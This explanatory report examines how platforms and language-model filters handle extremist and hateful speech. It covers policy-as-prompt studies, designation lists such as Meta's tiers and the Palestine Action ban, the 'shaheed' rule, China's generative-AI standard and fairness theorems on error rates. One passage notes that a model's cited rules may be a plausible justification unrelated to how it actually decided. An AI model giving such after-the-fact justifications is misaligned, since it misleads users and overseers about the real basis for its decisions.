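Models applying a long policy can reach different decisions by relying on different parts of it. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 to cite the rules that supported their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled. The policy has 177 rules, 40% of which neither model ever cited. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts.

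The two models usually chose the same label, and when they did, they also tended to cite the same rules. The correlation between their rankings of the most-cited rules was 0.82 for posts on which they agreed and 0.58 for posts on which they disagreed. When Gemma 4 labelled a post "rude" and Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions to it. One post crudely insulted both Christ and the reader. Gemma 4 labelled it "intolerance", citing the attack on Christian feelings, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it only "rude", citing the language.

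The policy does not seem to establish which rule should prevail in these cases. Two members of the research team reviewed the disagreements and agreed on the better decision for only 40% of the posts that were either rude or safe. An extremism policy would probably produce many such conflicts, because it has to forbid praise for violence and also make exceptions for history, news and satire. A longer policy can reduce these conflicts if it ranks its rules, but not if it only adds more rules.

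The citations are weaker evidence of how the models reached their decisions. A model can produce a plausible justification that had little to do with its answer, so a platform that publishes the cited rule may not be giving the user the real reason.

### Rules that survive rewording

Palla and colleagues tested how much a policy's presentation alone affects decisions. They had GPT-4o mini apply several versions of a policy to playlist requests that users had typed into a music streaming service and the service's moderators had labelled. The model was right 78.90% of the time with a version that had altered punctuation and 78.97% with a more concise version, but it gave different answers to some of the same requests. A company that looked only at average accuracy would not notice that changing the prompt had changed the outcome for particular users.

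The models in the Bluesky study were steadier on average. About 95% of their decisions stayed the same when the researchers added or removed whole parts of the policy, but that figure includes many posts that were obviously safe or unsafe. On the random sample, where few posts were unsafe, the same changes halved the number of flags.

Chakrabarti and colleagues used this sensitivity to find ambiguous rules. They wrote a policy and had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, paraphrase it. An AI labelling tool then applied both versions to the same posts. Where the labels differed, team members read the post, decided which label fit the policy better and clarified the policy's wording. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

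A policy that passes this test is reproducible in a limited sense, because rewording it rarely changes how one tool applies it. The tool could still misapply both versions in the same way, and another model could apply them differently. The test is easy to run, and government drafters could have used something like it. Phrases such as "permissive environment" in the British definition would probably have failed.

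The team's policies left out questions of truth and intention. Each policy consisted of a definition, a list of what was forbidden, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples, and it had to yield a yes or a no from English text alone. A rule against praising attacks by named groups would fit these restrictions, but the British definition would not, because it depends on what an ideology aims to do.

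Chakrabarti and colleagues also tried to stop their own model, CoPE, from relying on general ideas about harmful speech. The models in the extremism experiment may have relied on such ideas. For each subject they wrote strict, moderate and permissive policies, so the training data contained the same post with opposite labels. The model could get the labels right only by using the text of the policy.

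CoPE scored an F1 of 0.91 for hate speech on policies and posts excluded from its training, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, a far larger model. For harassment, CoPE scored only 0.73, and GPT-4o scored 0.30 because it missed most of the violations. CoPE's developers don't know whether harassment is inherently harder or their data was inconsistent. Most of the test labels came from the same process that produced the training labels, so high scores partly show that CoPE learned how its developers read their own policies. None of the seven subjects was extremism.

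*xList-Hate* (2026) notes that language models often disagree markedly about the same content and so don't share one stable notion of hate speech. It proposes replacing the single question of whether content is hate speech with a checklist. Separate questions can show where two models disagree, but somebody must still decide which combination of answers should lead to removal, as with Schmid's list of traits.

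### Examples instead of rules

If models use rules differently, a platform could give them past decisions instead. Majumdar and colleagues tried this with ten moderated posts for each of Bluesky's labels, along with ten safe posts. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy. Typical examples of each label worked best, while examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review led models to flag far too many posts. Examples cost more than written rules because the model has to process all of them, including any images, with every new post. For GPT-5.6, they cost 32 times as much.

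The case-based system in *Case as Judge* uses a much larger library and decides by a vote among the stored cases, so no language model makes the final decision. Researchers at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu tested it on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. This category is closer to extremism than most of Bluesky's categories are, since the hostility is often implicit or sarcastic. Across the four levels, the case library averaged about 85% precision and 84% recall, compared with about 50% for both measures from a language model given the policy but no examples.

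The platform then changed its policy, which changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. After the researchers updated the stored cases, the library's precision and recall both stayed at about 83%, while a model fine-tuned on labelled posts fell from about 77% to 65% on both measures. The comparison favours the library, because moderators had already worked out how the new policy applied to its cases. But it does show that a platform can change a filter's behaviour without retraining a model or finding the right wording for a prompt.

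In five runs on the same 5,000 posts, the case library always retrieved the same five closest precedents for each post. When GPT-6.1-sol summarised the posts in place of the researchers' own specialised software, the closest precedents changed between runs for about 8% of risky posts and 12% of safe ones.

The system is executable only with human help, because it sends a post to a person if no stored case is similar enough. The high scores don't show that it is faithful, because the same moderators labelled both the stored cases and the test posts.

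### When the text lacks the decisive fact

All these methods assume that a post contains enough information for a decision. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examines a case where it often doesn't. Members of some groups have reclaimed slurs that others use against them, so the same word can express solidarity or contempt depending on who says it. Chance and Chang gave eight AI systems 300 posts, each containing one of three such slurs. Members of the relevant communities had labelled the posts as reclaimed or derogatory. Four of the systems were general-purpose language models and four were built for moderation.

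The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority label, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. For a slur that Black communities have reclaimed, nearly every system had a negative kappa, which means less agreement than chance would produce. WildGuard, which is designed to detect harmful requests to chatbots, marked every reclaimed use as harmful.

The researchers then gave some of the systems explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. Four improved and two got worse. The systems' justifications changed more than their decisions did, using words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and much less of the vocabulary that had been specific to each slur. The word "reclamatory", which came from the new prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a post was *not* reclaimed. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, was among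 the systems that improved, but it gave lower violation scores to reclaimed and derogatory posts alike. This corrected many false alarms without making the model better at telling the two apart.

The study's design partly explains the low agreement. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt didn't tell the models to do the same. The researchers also had to convert some systems' output, such as a general safety warning, into a verdict on reclamation, which those systems weren't designed to give. The sample was small and the models were several generations old.

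Newer models may recognise more of the clues in a post, but they can't recover a fact the post leaves out. A slogan such as "Glory to Hamas!" raises the same difficulty. A platform could add details about the account to the prompt, but it would then need rules about how much a person's identity or past posts should count, and two people could receive different decisions for the same sentence.

### Choosing a model

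Neumann and colleagues point out that a model's developer also gives it instructions, which take priority over those of customers such as platforms. Both these instructions and the developer's training choices affect the model's answers. A platform that adopts a model therefore adopts some of the developer's judgements about harmful speech, often without being able to inspect them.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tried to measure these built-in judgements. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with mostly hateful set phrases, and ran them through seven systems. They deliberately gave the systems no definition of hate speech, so the results show each system's defaults, not how well it follows a policy. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 out of 1 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for a moderation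 service from Mistral.

Scores from different systems aren't fully comparable, because a platform can set a different threshold for each, so it is more informative to compare groups within one system. Mistral's service gave the insults an average score of 0.97 when they targeted Christians and 0.94 when they targeted "woke people". OpenAI's moderation service gave the same insults 0.81 and 0.42. OpenAI's gap may be deliberate, since hate-speech policies usually protect religion and not political opinion. But a platform that replaced one service with the other could greatly change how it treats attacks on a political group without changing its own policy.

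The systems also differed on sentences that praised a group but contained a slur against it. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where the two researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service still treated the slur as harmful, while other systems seemed to give more weight to the overall sentiment. Either approach could be a reasonable policy, but a platform that buys one of these systems might not know which approach it uses.

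Platforms can't always keep the model they tested, either. Many used Perspective API, which Google is retiring, and must now find a replacement. If they move to policy-as-prompt, they will be able to read the policy but may find it harder to trace mistakes. Palla and colleagues observe that a wrong decision could come from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both. A platform that rewrites a rule after every error may be trying to fix a problem that lies in the model.

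## How working filters handle extremism: lists, rulebooks and their errors

Platforms have filtered extremist content for years without agreeing on what extremism is. They mostly ask narrower questions, such as whether a post praises a listed group or contains a file that someone has already judged to be extremist.

### Lists of groups

Meta says it designates groups for their behaviour, but much of its list comes from the US government. Its top tier, Tier 1, includes everyone the United States has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation, a global terrorist or a drug kingpin. Meta's list is therefore at least as extensive as the American ones, according to the Oversight Board's 2024 policy advisory opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*.

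Meta can add names to those on the American lists, but it can't freely remove the American names. The company's reply to the Board, Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, sets three conditions for removing a group. The United States must no longer designate it under those programmes, it must have stopped taking part in violence or hate, and it must not be a symbol of violence or hate or a means of inciting them. A group that disarmed decades ago stays on Meta's list while the United States still designates it under one of those programmes. An American foreign-policy decision can therefore limit what someone in Beirut or Lahore may write about a local movement.

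Meta doesn't publish its list, so outsiders know it mainly from the version The Intercept published in 2021. In an earlier case, the Board recommended that Meta publish the list or at least give examples of the names on it. In its 2024 opinion, the Board asked for the number of names in each tier and the number added and removed each year. Meta declined, saying that totals without the full list would be "data without meaning". Moderators can look up a name on the list, but users can't, nor can anyone trying to rebuild the filter or check whether it treats political sides alike.

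Russia's Ministry of Justice has kept a public Federal List of Extremist Materials since 2007. It adds a text, song, video or image after a court has declared it extremist, and the list has more than 5,000 entries. Some entries describe an item so loosely that a reader can't be sure which file the court meant, so even a public list may not be reproducible.

The Russian list also shows how exceptions require the same judgements that a list was meant to avoid. In 2015 a court on the island of Sakhalin banned a book that quoted the Koran. After an outcry, parliament exempted the scriptures of Christianity, Islam, Judaism and Buddhism. Two years later another court accepted an argument that the Jehovah's Witnesses' translation of the Bible was not a Bible, and banned it.

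### Lists of files

Companies can share a list of files more easily than a definition. GIFCT, the technology companies' counter-terrorism forum, runs a database of hashes, the digital fingerprints that let a filter recognise a file. A member that finds a terrorist video can add its hash, and other members can search for copies without exchanging the video. Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, according to GIFCT (2026).

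Somebody must still decide which files qualify. GIFCT at first accepted only material linked to groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, which mostly covers al-Qaeda, Islamic State and the Taliban. Companies from different countries could all accept that standard, but it left out most far-right terrorism, including attacks by people who belonged to no organisation. After a white supremacist livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, GIFCT began to cover footage made by attackers, whatever their ideology. It now has a procedure for responding to attacks as they happen, which it activated 14 times in 2025.

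The database became more even-handed when its builders added a criterion based on what a file shows. That criterion works well for an attacker's own video, which is easy to identify, but less well for a political speech that inspired the attacker.

A shared list also spreads mistakes. GIFCT lets members decide what to do with a match, but if one company wrongly adds a news clip, every member that removes matches automatically will remove it too. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes an outside research consortium's recommendations for making the database more accurate and transparent. GIFCT planned to adopt them during 2025.

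### Palestine Action: a list entry in dispute

Palestine Action is a British group whose activists have damaged arms factories and military aircraft in protest at Britain's links with Israel. The government banned it under the Terrorism Act 2000 in July 2025, which made inviting support for it a crime. Before the ban, "Everyone should support Palestine Action" was a lawful political opinion. A filter that followed the British list had to start removing that sentence, at least for users in Britain, although its meaning hadn't changed.

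The filter's operators also had to decide what to do with older posts about Palestine Action, which were lawful when written, and with posts from countries where the group is legal. They had to distinguish support for the group from opposition to the ban, since someone can think the government was wrong to ban it and still dislike everything the group does.

In February 2026 three High Court judges found the ban on Palestine Action unlawful. A court can leave a ban in force while the government appeals, so a filter that tracked the official register could have treated the same post differently from one that tracked the latest judgment. In June five Court of Appeal judges ruled that the ban was lawful and a "justified and proportionate" interference with free expression. The Jewish Chronicle's *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (2026) reported that more than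 700 cases against supporters were then set to proceed.

The Supreme Court heard a further appeal in November and reserved judgment, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). No decision had appeared by early December, so support for the group remains restricted. If the judges quash the ban, a platform that wants to restore posts will need a record of which ones it removed because of this entry.

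The two sides also dispute whether the group belongs on the list. Lawyers for its co-founder, Huda Ammori, told the court that officials had assessed only three of its 385 actions over five years as terrorism. The Home Office replied that serious damage to property can count as terrorism without violence or any intent to endanger life, and that the Court of Appeal had rejected the portrayal of the group as a non-violent protest group. Both the figure and the reply can be correct, because the Act sets no minimum share of a group's actions that must be terrorist. A filter that uses the list treats support for the group the same way whether the writer had in mind the three actions or the other 382.

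A platform's definition might give a different answer from British law. Meta's definition of terrorism covers property damage only when linked to death or serious harm. Under Meta's current policy, a group that attacked infrastructure without harming anyone would at most belong in Tier 2, which has looser rules. Green's Prospect magazine commentary, *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, describes an already broad law now matched with broad ministerial powers. The entry on the list is precise only because a minister has already used those powers.

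### What people may say about a listed group

Until December 2023, Meta banned "praise" of Tier 1 groups. Praise included speaking positively about a group, giving it a sense of achievement, justifying its violence and aligning oneself with its ideology. Meta now bans "glorification", which means justifying a group's violence or hatred, celebrating it as an achievement, or wishing to be a member. A post that admires a Tier 1 group's hospitals would have counted as praise under the old rule, but it isn't glorification.

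Meta could still remove that post under another new rule. For Tier 1, it also prohibits "unclear references", which include positive remarks that don't glorify violence. Meta therefore narrowed one rule by changing praise to glorification, but added another that covers some of the same posts. The table shows how the current policy treats common kinds of post. Tier 2 includes armed groups that fight soldiers without deliberately targeting civilians.

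| What the post does | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Justifies or celebrates the group's violence | Remove | Remove |
| Raises money or recruits for the group | Remove | Remove |
| Claims to speak as a member | Remove | Remove |
| Passes on the group's official statement without comment | Remove | Leave up |
| Shows a leader's photograph without a caption | May remove | Leave up |
| Reports on the group, discusses it neutrally or condemns it | Leave up | Leave up |

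Support is the easiest of these to recognise because it offers practical help, such as a bank account number or a recruiter's address. Glorification depends more on tone. Meta's example is "Hizbul Mujahideen is winning the war for a free and independent Kashmir". An Indian general who feared defeat might also write that the group was winning, but probably not that it was fighting for freedom. The moderator has to notice the words "free and independent" and decide whether the writer means them.

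Meta's rules make an explicit exception for news reporting, but moderators have often failed to apply it. The Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of an Urdu newspaper's post about a Taliban announcement on educating girls, and of a shared Al Jazeera report about a listed group's threat of violence. It also restored a post that used a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, to make a point about American politics. In all three cases, the post named a listed group or person without approving of them. The Board chooses its cases, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

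The policy has exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, but none specifically for mourning. If a woman posts a photograph of her dead brother with the words "rest in peace", and he belonged to a Tier 1 group, a moderator could treat the post as a positive reference. It would be safer for her to object to the way he died, because the policy allows people to discuss the human rights of listed individuals.

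Meta allows satire that mocks or criticises the extremist view it repeats, but says it needs extra context to apply this exception. It also counts "unclear humor" about Tier 1 groups as an unclear reference. Comedians who make their disapproval obvious are therefore safer than those who speak in character and trust the audience to understand.

### The word "shaheed"

People often translate the Arabic word "shaheed" as "martyr". It can honour someone who died attacking civilians, but Arabic speakers also use it for soldiers, accident victims and people killed in terrorist attacks. It is also a personal name, and speakers of many other languages have borrowed the word.

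For years Meta removed any post that used the word "shaheed" to refer to a person on its list. It did not apply its exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation, and a removal could count as a severe strike against the user's account. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word had probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

This rule was about as executable and reproducible as a rule on extremist speech can be, because a moderator only had to recognise the word and identify the person. But it was unfaithful, and Meta admitted that it was removing speech that wasn't meant as praise and didn't contribute to any risk of harm. The company began to review the rule in 2020, failed to reach a consensus, and in February 2023 asked the Board what to do.

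The rule had neutral wording. It covered translations of "martyr" in any language and listed people of any ideology on any continent. But it mostly affected Arabic speakers and others who use the word, many of them Muslim, and the Oversight Board found serious implications for equality. Some of its advisers, though, feared that leaving the word unmoderated would make terrorist groups seem normal and help them recruit.

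The Board recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one (or advocacy of doing so), or a reference to an attack that Meta had listed. Meta had proposed six signals, including military language and references to arson or looting. The Board's shorter list allows more reports and memories of war, in which military language is hard to avoid. The Board also wanted the ordinary exceptions to apply even when a post contained a signal.

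Meta saw a difficulty with those exceptions. If a post calls a listed man "shaheed" and shows him holding a rifle, a moderator may find it hard to tell whether the post is neutral discussion. Two moderators will nearly always agree that the photograph contains a rifle, but they might disagree about whether the discussion is neutral. The new rule is therefore more faithful than the old one but somewhat less reproducible.

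Meta tried the new guidance on real posts from several countries and concluded that the three signals caught the most harmful posts without unduly restricting speech. In July 2024, it agreed to adopt the recommendation in full. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that the Board's data team later found 19.5% more daily posts containing the word among those with over 50,000 views. This suggests that the old rule had suppressed a good deal of widely read speech. The increase doesn't measure how many mistakes were corrected, since some of the extra posts may have been harmful and events in the Middle East may have led people to use the word more.

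### China's numerical targets

The Chinese government has gone further than Western governments in setting numerical targets for political filtering. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is a national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. It covers what they generate, and only incidentally what users write, but drafting it posed the same problem as designing an extremism filter.

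The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, encouraging separatism, and promoting terrorism or extremism. Nine others concern discrimination, and the rest deal with commercial violations, individual rights and unreliable answers. Under the standard, a company should build a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the first eight risks, and update it every week.

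It should also write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update them every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the system's answers must contain none of the risks. A system could therefore pass with 100 risky answers out of 1,000. It would probably fail much less often in ordinary use, because the standard describes the test questions as ones capable of provoking risky answers.

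A company could pass that test by building a chatbot that refused to discuss politics at all. To prevent this, the standard calls for two more sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the system should refuse and one that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set. If they draw 300, the system must refuse at least 285 from the first set and no more than 15 from the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, though the system's answers must also avoid the 31 risks.

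These targets are easier to set because the Chinese authorities don't need a neutral rule, one that a communist and an anti-communist could both accept. The Chinese standard names the system it protects and puts opposition to that system in the same group of risks as terrorism. The British drafters, by contrast, had to protect parliamentary democracy without treating republicans or angry critics as extremists.

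Even so, the standard doesn't define extremism. The word appears in one line, and each company writes its own keywords, questions and criteria for judging the answers. Two companies could both score 95% while treating the same question differently. The targets work as a specification only if officials can tell a company that its questions or criteria are wrong, which amounts to naming the state as judge and accepting its decisions.

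The standard shows that an authority that has given up on neutrality can set up a political filter, measure it and require improvements. It is less clear how strictly officials enforce the standard. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, doubts that they can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

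### Borderline content

Many platforms also act against posts that break no rule. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to being forbidden, wherever the company draws the line. He proposed showing such posts to fewer people. In 2019 YouTube began recommending borderline videos less often. It reported that year that Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended to them from channels they didn't subscribe to.

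This approach makes each error less serious, because a wrongly demoted post is still available to anyone who looks for it. It also avoids treating two nearly identical posts very differently. But the platform now needs a second boundary, between borderline and ordinary content, and has to define it by its distance from a line that moderators already disagree about. Errors are also harder to discover. People notice when a post is removed and can appeal, but they may never learn that the platform has shown a post to fewer readers.

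### Choosing which errors to make

Platforms handle so many posts that they will always make mistakes. In the law review article *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argues that they must therefore decide how many errors are reasonable and which kinds they prefer. When Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks in March 2020 to stop profiteering, its software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while some profiteers' advertisements still got through. A better rule might have reduced both kinds of error, but Facebook would still have had to choose between blocking more volunteers and letting more profiteers through.

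Douek thinks platforms should be open about their error rates and explain how they weigh free speech against other interests. On this view, a platform specifying a filter should define extremism and also state whether it would rather miss propaganda or remove journalism.

A British tool from 2018 illustrates how small an error rate can be when the target is narrow. The Home Office announced that software it had commissioned could detect 94% of Islamic State's propaganda videos with 99.995% accuracy, so that only about 50 of a million randomly chosen videos would need a further human check. Suppose those 50 were all innocent. If the million also included 100 propaganda videos, the tool would find 94 of them, and about 65% of the 144 flagged videos would be propaganda. If it included only ten, that share would fall to about 16%. A person could still check the 60 or so flagged videos quickly,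 so the tool would be useful if the government's figures were right. But it was designed to detect one organisation's videos, so its results are weak evidence of how well software could recognise extremism in general.

Wrongful removals can do harm even when they are rare. In 2017 YouTube removed thousands of videos of the Syrian war after introducing new software to find extremist material. Activists and monitoring groups had posted many of them as evidence of atrocities. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 pieces of online content cited in its reports and found that 619 of them, or 11%, were gone. Users may have deleted some of these themselves. Such footage can matter in court. The International Criminal Court's 2017 arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, relied partly on videos of killings that had circulated on social media.

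A platform can reduce this harm by hiding a video from the public and keeping a copy for investigators. This doesn't make the classifier more accurate, and it helps less with videos that software blocks at upload, because investigators may never learn that they existed.

Deciding which errors to accept can also be political. In April 2019 the news site Motherboard reported that a Twitter employee who worked on machine learning had told colleagues that aggressive filtering of Islamic State also affected innocent accounts, such as Arabic-language broadcasters, and that society accepted this side effect. In other conversations, according to the report, he said that Twitter didn't filter white supremacists as aggressively because doing so could catch some Republican politicians. Twitter replied that this did not accurately describe its policies or enforcement.

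The report is weak evidence about what Twitter's software would have done, because it relied on one employee's remarks and included no test results. It also didn't establish that any politician had posted white supremacist material. The reasoning it attributed to the employee still matters for neutrality. A company that tolerates errors against Arabic broadcasters but not against American politicians isn't applying its rules neutrally, even if those rules don't name a side and its classifiers are equally accurate for both groups.

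In January 2025, Meta openly changed which kind of error it preferred to risk. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company had been removing millions of items a day and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Meta would stop using software to search for less serious violations, wait for users to report them instead, and require more confidence before removing a post. It also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender.

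Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%, and the share for bullying and harassment rose slightly. These figures are consistent with the trade-off Douek describes, but changes to the rules and events in the news may also have contributed. Kaplan's estimate implies that 80–90% of removals were correct in late 2024, and Meta put precision on Facebook at about 91% in June 2026, but the company may have calculated the two figures differently.

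The effect on extremist content is harder to judge. Kaplan listed terrorism among the serious violations that Meta's software would keep searching for, so averages across all of Meta's rules may not apply to terrorism. Meta has declined to publish the accuracy of its classifiers for dangerous organisations by language or region. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta is more likely to wrongly remove an Arabic speaker's post about a listed group than an English speaker's.

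## The mathematics of a politically neutral classifier

Even if Meta published its classifiers' error rates for every language, region and political side, readers would still have to decide which rates should be equal, and some of the obvious candidates can't all be equal at once. Researchers proved this during a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied, also correctly, that defendants labelled high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

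### Three kinds of equality

The same dispute could arise over a filter that handles posts from two political sides, A and B. Let R mean that the filter removes a post and V that the post violates the rule. P(R | A) is then the probability that the filter removes a post, given that it comes from side A. The two sides could be equal in any of these ways:

- Equal removal rates, which statisticians call independence: P(R | A) = P(R | B). The filter removes the same share of each side's posts.
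- Equal error rates, or separation: P(R | not V, A) = P(R | not V, B) and P(R | V, A) = P(R | V, B). A permitted post runs the same risk of removal whichever side it comes from, and a forbidden post has the same chance of being caught.
- Equal precision: P(V | R, A) = P(V | R, B). A removed post is equally likely to have broken the rule whichever side it comes from.

People usually take neutral effect to mean equal removal rates. In *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020) warn that equal removal rates may be unachievable and even undesirable if one side posts more toxic content. Equal error rates avoid this problem because permitted posts are compared only with permitted posts, and forbidden posts only with forbidden posts. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson went on to apply the first two criteria to YouTube.

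COMPAS's developer defended equal precision. A stricter condition, called sufficiency, also requires that the posts left up be equally likely to break the rule on both sides.

### The equation behind the conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the COMPAS dispute with an equation that follows from the definitions. Take a side with N posts and a base rate of p, so that pN posts break the rule. The filter catches recall × pN of them. Precision is the share of removed posts that break the rule, so for each correct removal there are (1 − precision)/precision mistaken ones. Multiplying these gives the number of permitted posts the filter removes. Dividing by the number of permitted posts, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

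false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

If a classifier has the same precision and recall for two political sides but their base rates differ, its false positive rates must differ too. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have had both equal precision and equal error rates for the two groups.

Suppose each side writes 10,000 posts, of which 200 break the rule on side A and 100 on side B, and the filter has a precision and recall of 0.8 for each side. On side A, it catches 160 violations and wrongly removes 40 permitted posts, for 200 removals in all. On side B, it catches 80 and wrongly removes 20, for 100 removals. Side A has 9,800 permitted posts, so its false positive rate is 40/9,800, or 0.41%. Side B's is 20/9,900, or 0.20%. The filter is therefore about twice as likely to remove a permitted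 post from side A, even though its precision and recall are the same for both sides.

The table shows three ways to equalise the false positive rates, with the numbers of posts rounded.

| Change to the filter | Posts removed (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Precision (A, B) | Recall (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 100 | 0.41%, 0.20% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% |
| Fewer mistakes on side A | 180, 100 | 0.20%, 0.20% | 89%, 80% | 80%, 80% |
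| More mistakes on side B | 200, 120 | 0.41%, 0.41% | 80%, 66% | 80%, 80% |
| More of side A's violations missed | 99, 100 | 0.20%, 0.20% | 80%, 80% | 40%, 80% |

The first two changes hold recall fixed, so precision has to differ. Making fewer mistakes on side A is the best option because it harms nobody, but the platform would need a better classifier or reviewers who know side A's slang. Raising the threshold for side A would also reduce mistakes, but the classifier would usually miss more violations. Making more mistakes on side B would be perverse because the platform would remove innocent posts just to even up the figures.

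The last change keeps precision equal and makes the number of removals almost equal, but it leaves up about 121 of side A's 200 forbidden posts and 20 of side B's 100. About 1.2% of the side A posts still online would break the rule, compared with 0.2% for side B, so this filter fails the full sufficiency condition.

### Scores and the two exceptions

Many classifiers give each post a score instead of a yes or no. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about three conditions on scores that represent probabilities. The first, calibration, requires that 70% of each side's posts with a score of 0.7 break the rule, and likewise for every other score. The second requires forbidden posts to have the same average score on both sides, and the third requires the same for permitted posts. A system can meet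 all three only if the two sides have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

The proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of forbidden posts and y the average score of permitted ones, the same for both sides. Calibration makes each side's overall average score equal to its base rate, so:

p(A) = p(A) × x + (1 − p(A)) × y

p(B) = p(B) × x + (1 − p(B)) × y

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p(A) − p(B) = (p(A) − p(B)) × (x − y). If the base rates differ, x − y must equal 1. Because scores run from 0 to 1, every forbidden post must then score 1 and every permitted post 0. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced. Kleinberg and colleagues note that it applies equally to human decision-makers, so a platform can't avoid the problem by replacing its software with moderators.

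*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, any two of the three full criteria conflict. A score can satisfy both independence and separation only if it carries no information about which posts break the rule. For example, a filter that removed 1% of each side's posts at random would meet both criteria but be useless. A score can satisfy both separation and sufficiency only if it identifies rule-breaking posts perfectly, and no score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency.

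A perfect filter would have equal error rates and equal precision for both sides, but it would still remove twice as many posts from side A as from side B. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites a proof that if removal rates are forced to be equal, the two sides' overall error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Here that difference is one percentage point, which means at least 100 posts wrongly removed or wrongly left up.

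A yes-or-no filter can also avoid the trade-off in Chouldechova's equation by never removing a permitted post. Its precision is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero for both sides, whatever their base rates, and recall can be equal at any level. For example, a filter that caught half of each side's violations and removed no permitted posts would have equal precision and equal error rates without being perfect. A narrow filter for the clearest incitement might come close, but it would still remove more posts from side A.

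### Approximate fairness

In practice, the rates don't have to match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) calculated that if the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and precision may differ by up to five percentage points, many combinations of these measures are possible, even when base rates differ by almost 20 points. The number of possible combinations is highest when both base rates are near 50%. Extremism is far rarer than that, but the filter in the example is still well within the five-point allowance, since its precision and recall are the same for both sides and its false positive rates differ by only 0.2 points.

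This result is consistent with the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can roughly satisfy their conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal, and base rates of 2% and 1% are close in absolute terms. In Smola and Smola's formula for the minimum unfairness, the difference in removal rates plus the larger of the differences in false positive rate and recall must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by (recall − false positive rate). In the example, that minimum is about 0.8 percentage points, and the filter that makes fewer mistakes on side A achieves it exactly.

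A small difference in error rates can still matter. If each side published a million permitted posts, the original filter would wrongly remove about 4,100 from side A and 2,000 from side B. People on side A would reasonably object to being wrongly silenced twice as often, even though the gap is only 0.2 percentage points.

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) explains that a tolerance can be set as a difference or a ratio. The 80% rule in discrimination law, for example, requires one group's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the other's. In the example, the filter leaves up 98% of side A's posts and 99% of side B's, which passes. If the platform compares removals instead, side B's rate of 1% is half of side A's 2%, which fails. Under a five-point limit on the difference in removal rates, a filter could remove every forbidden post from side A and none from side B and still pass,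 because the rates would be 2% and zero. For rare violations, a platform should therefore publish ratios and numbers of posts as well as percentage-point differences.

### Choosing which equality matters

Smola and Smola say the right criterion depends on the setting, since a court might care most about equal error rates and an employer about selecting the same share of each group. Removing posts is more like punishing people than sharing out jobs, because nobody is entitled to a quota of forbidden posts. This favours equal error rates over equal removal rates. Wrongful removals hurt writers, while missed violations hurt the people a post attacks or incites others to attack. A platform might accept unequal recall for a while to stop wrongly removing one side's permitted posts.

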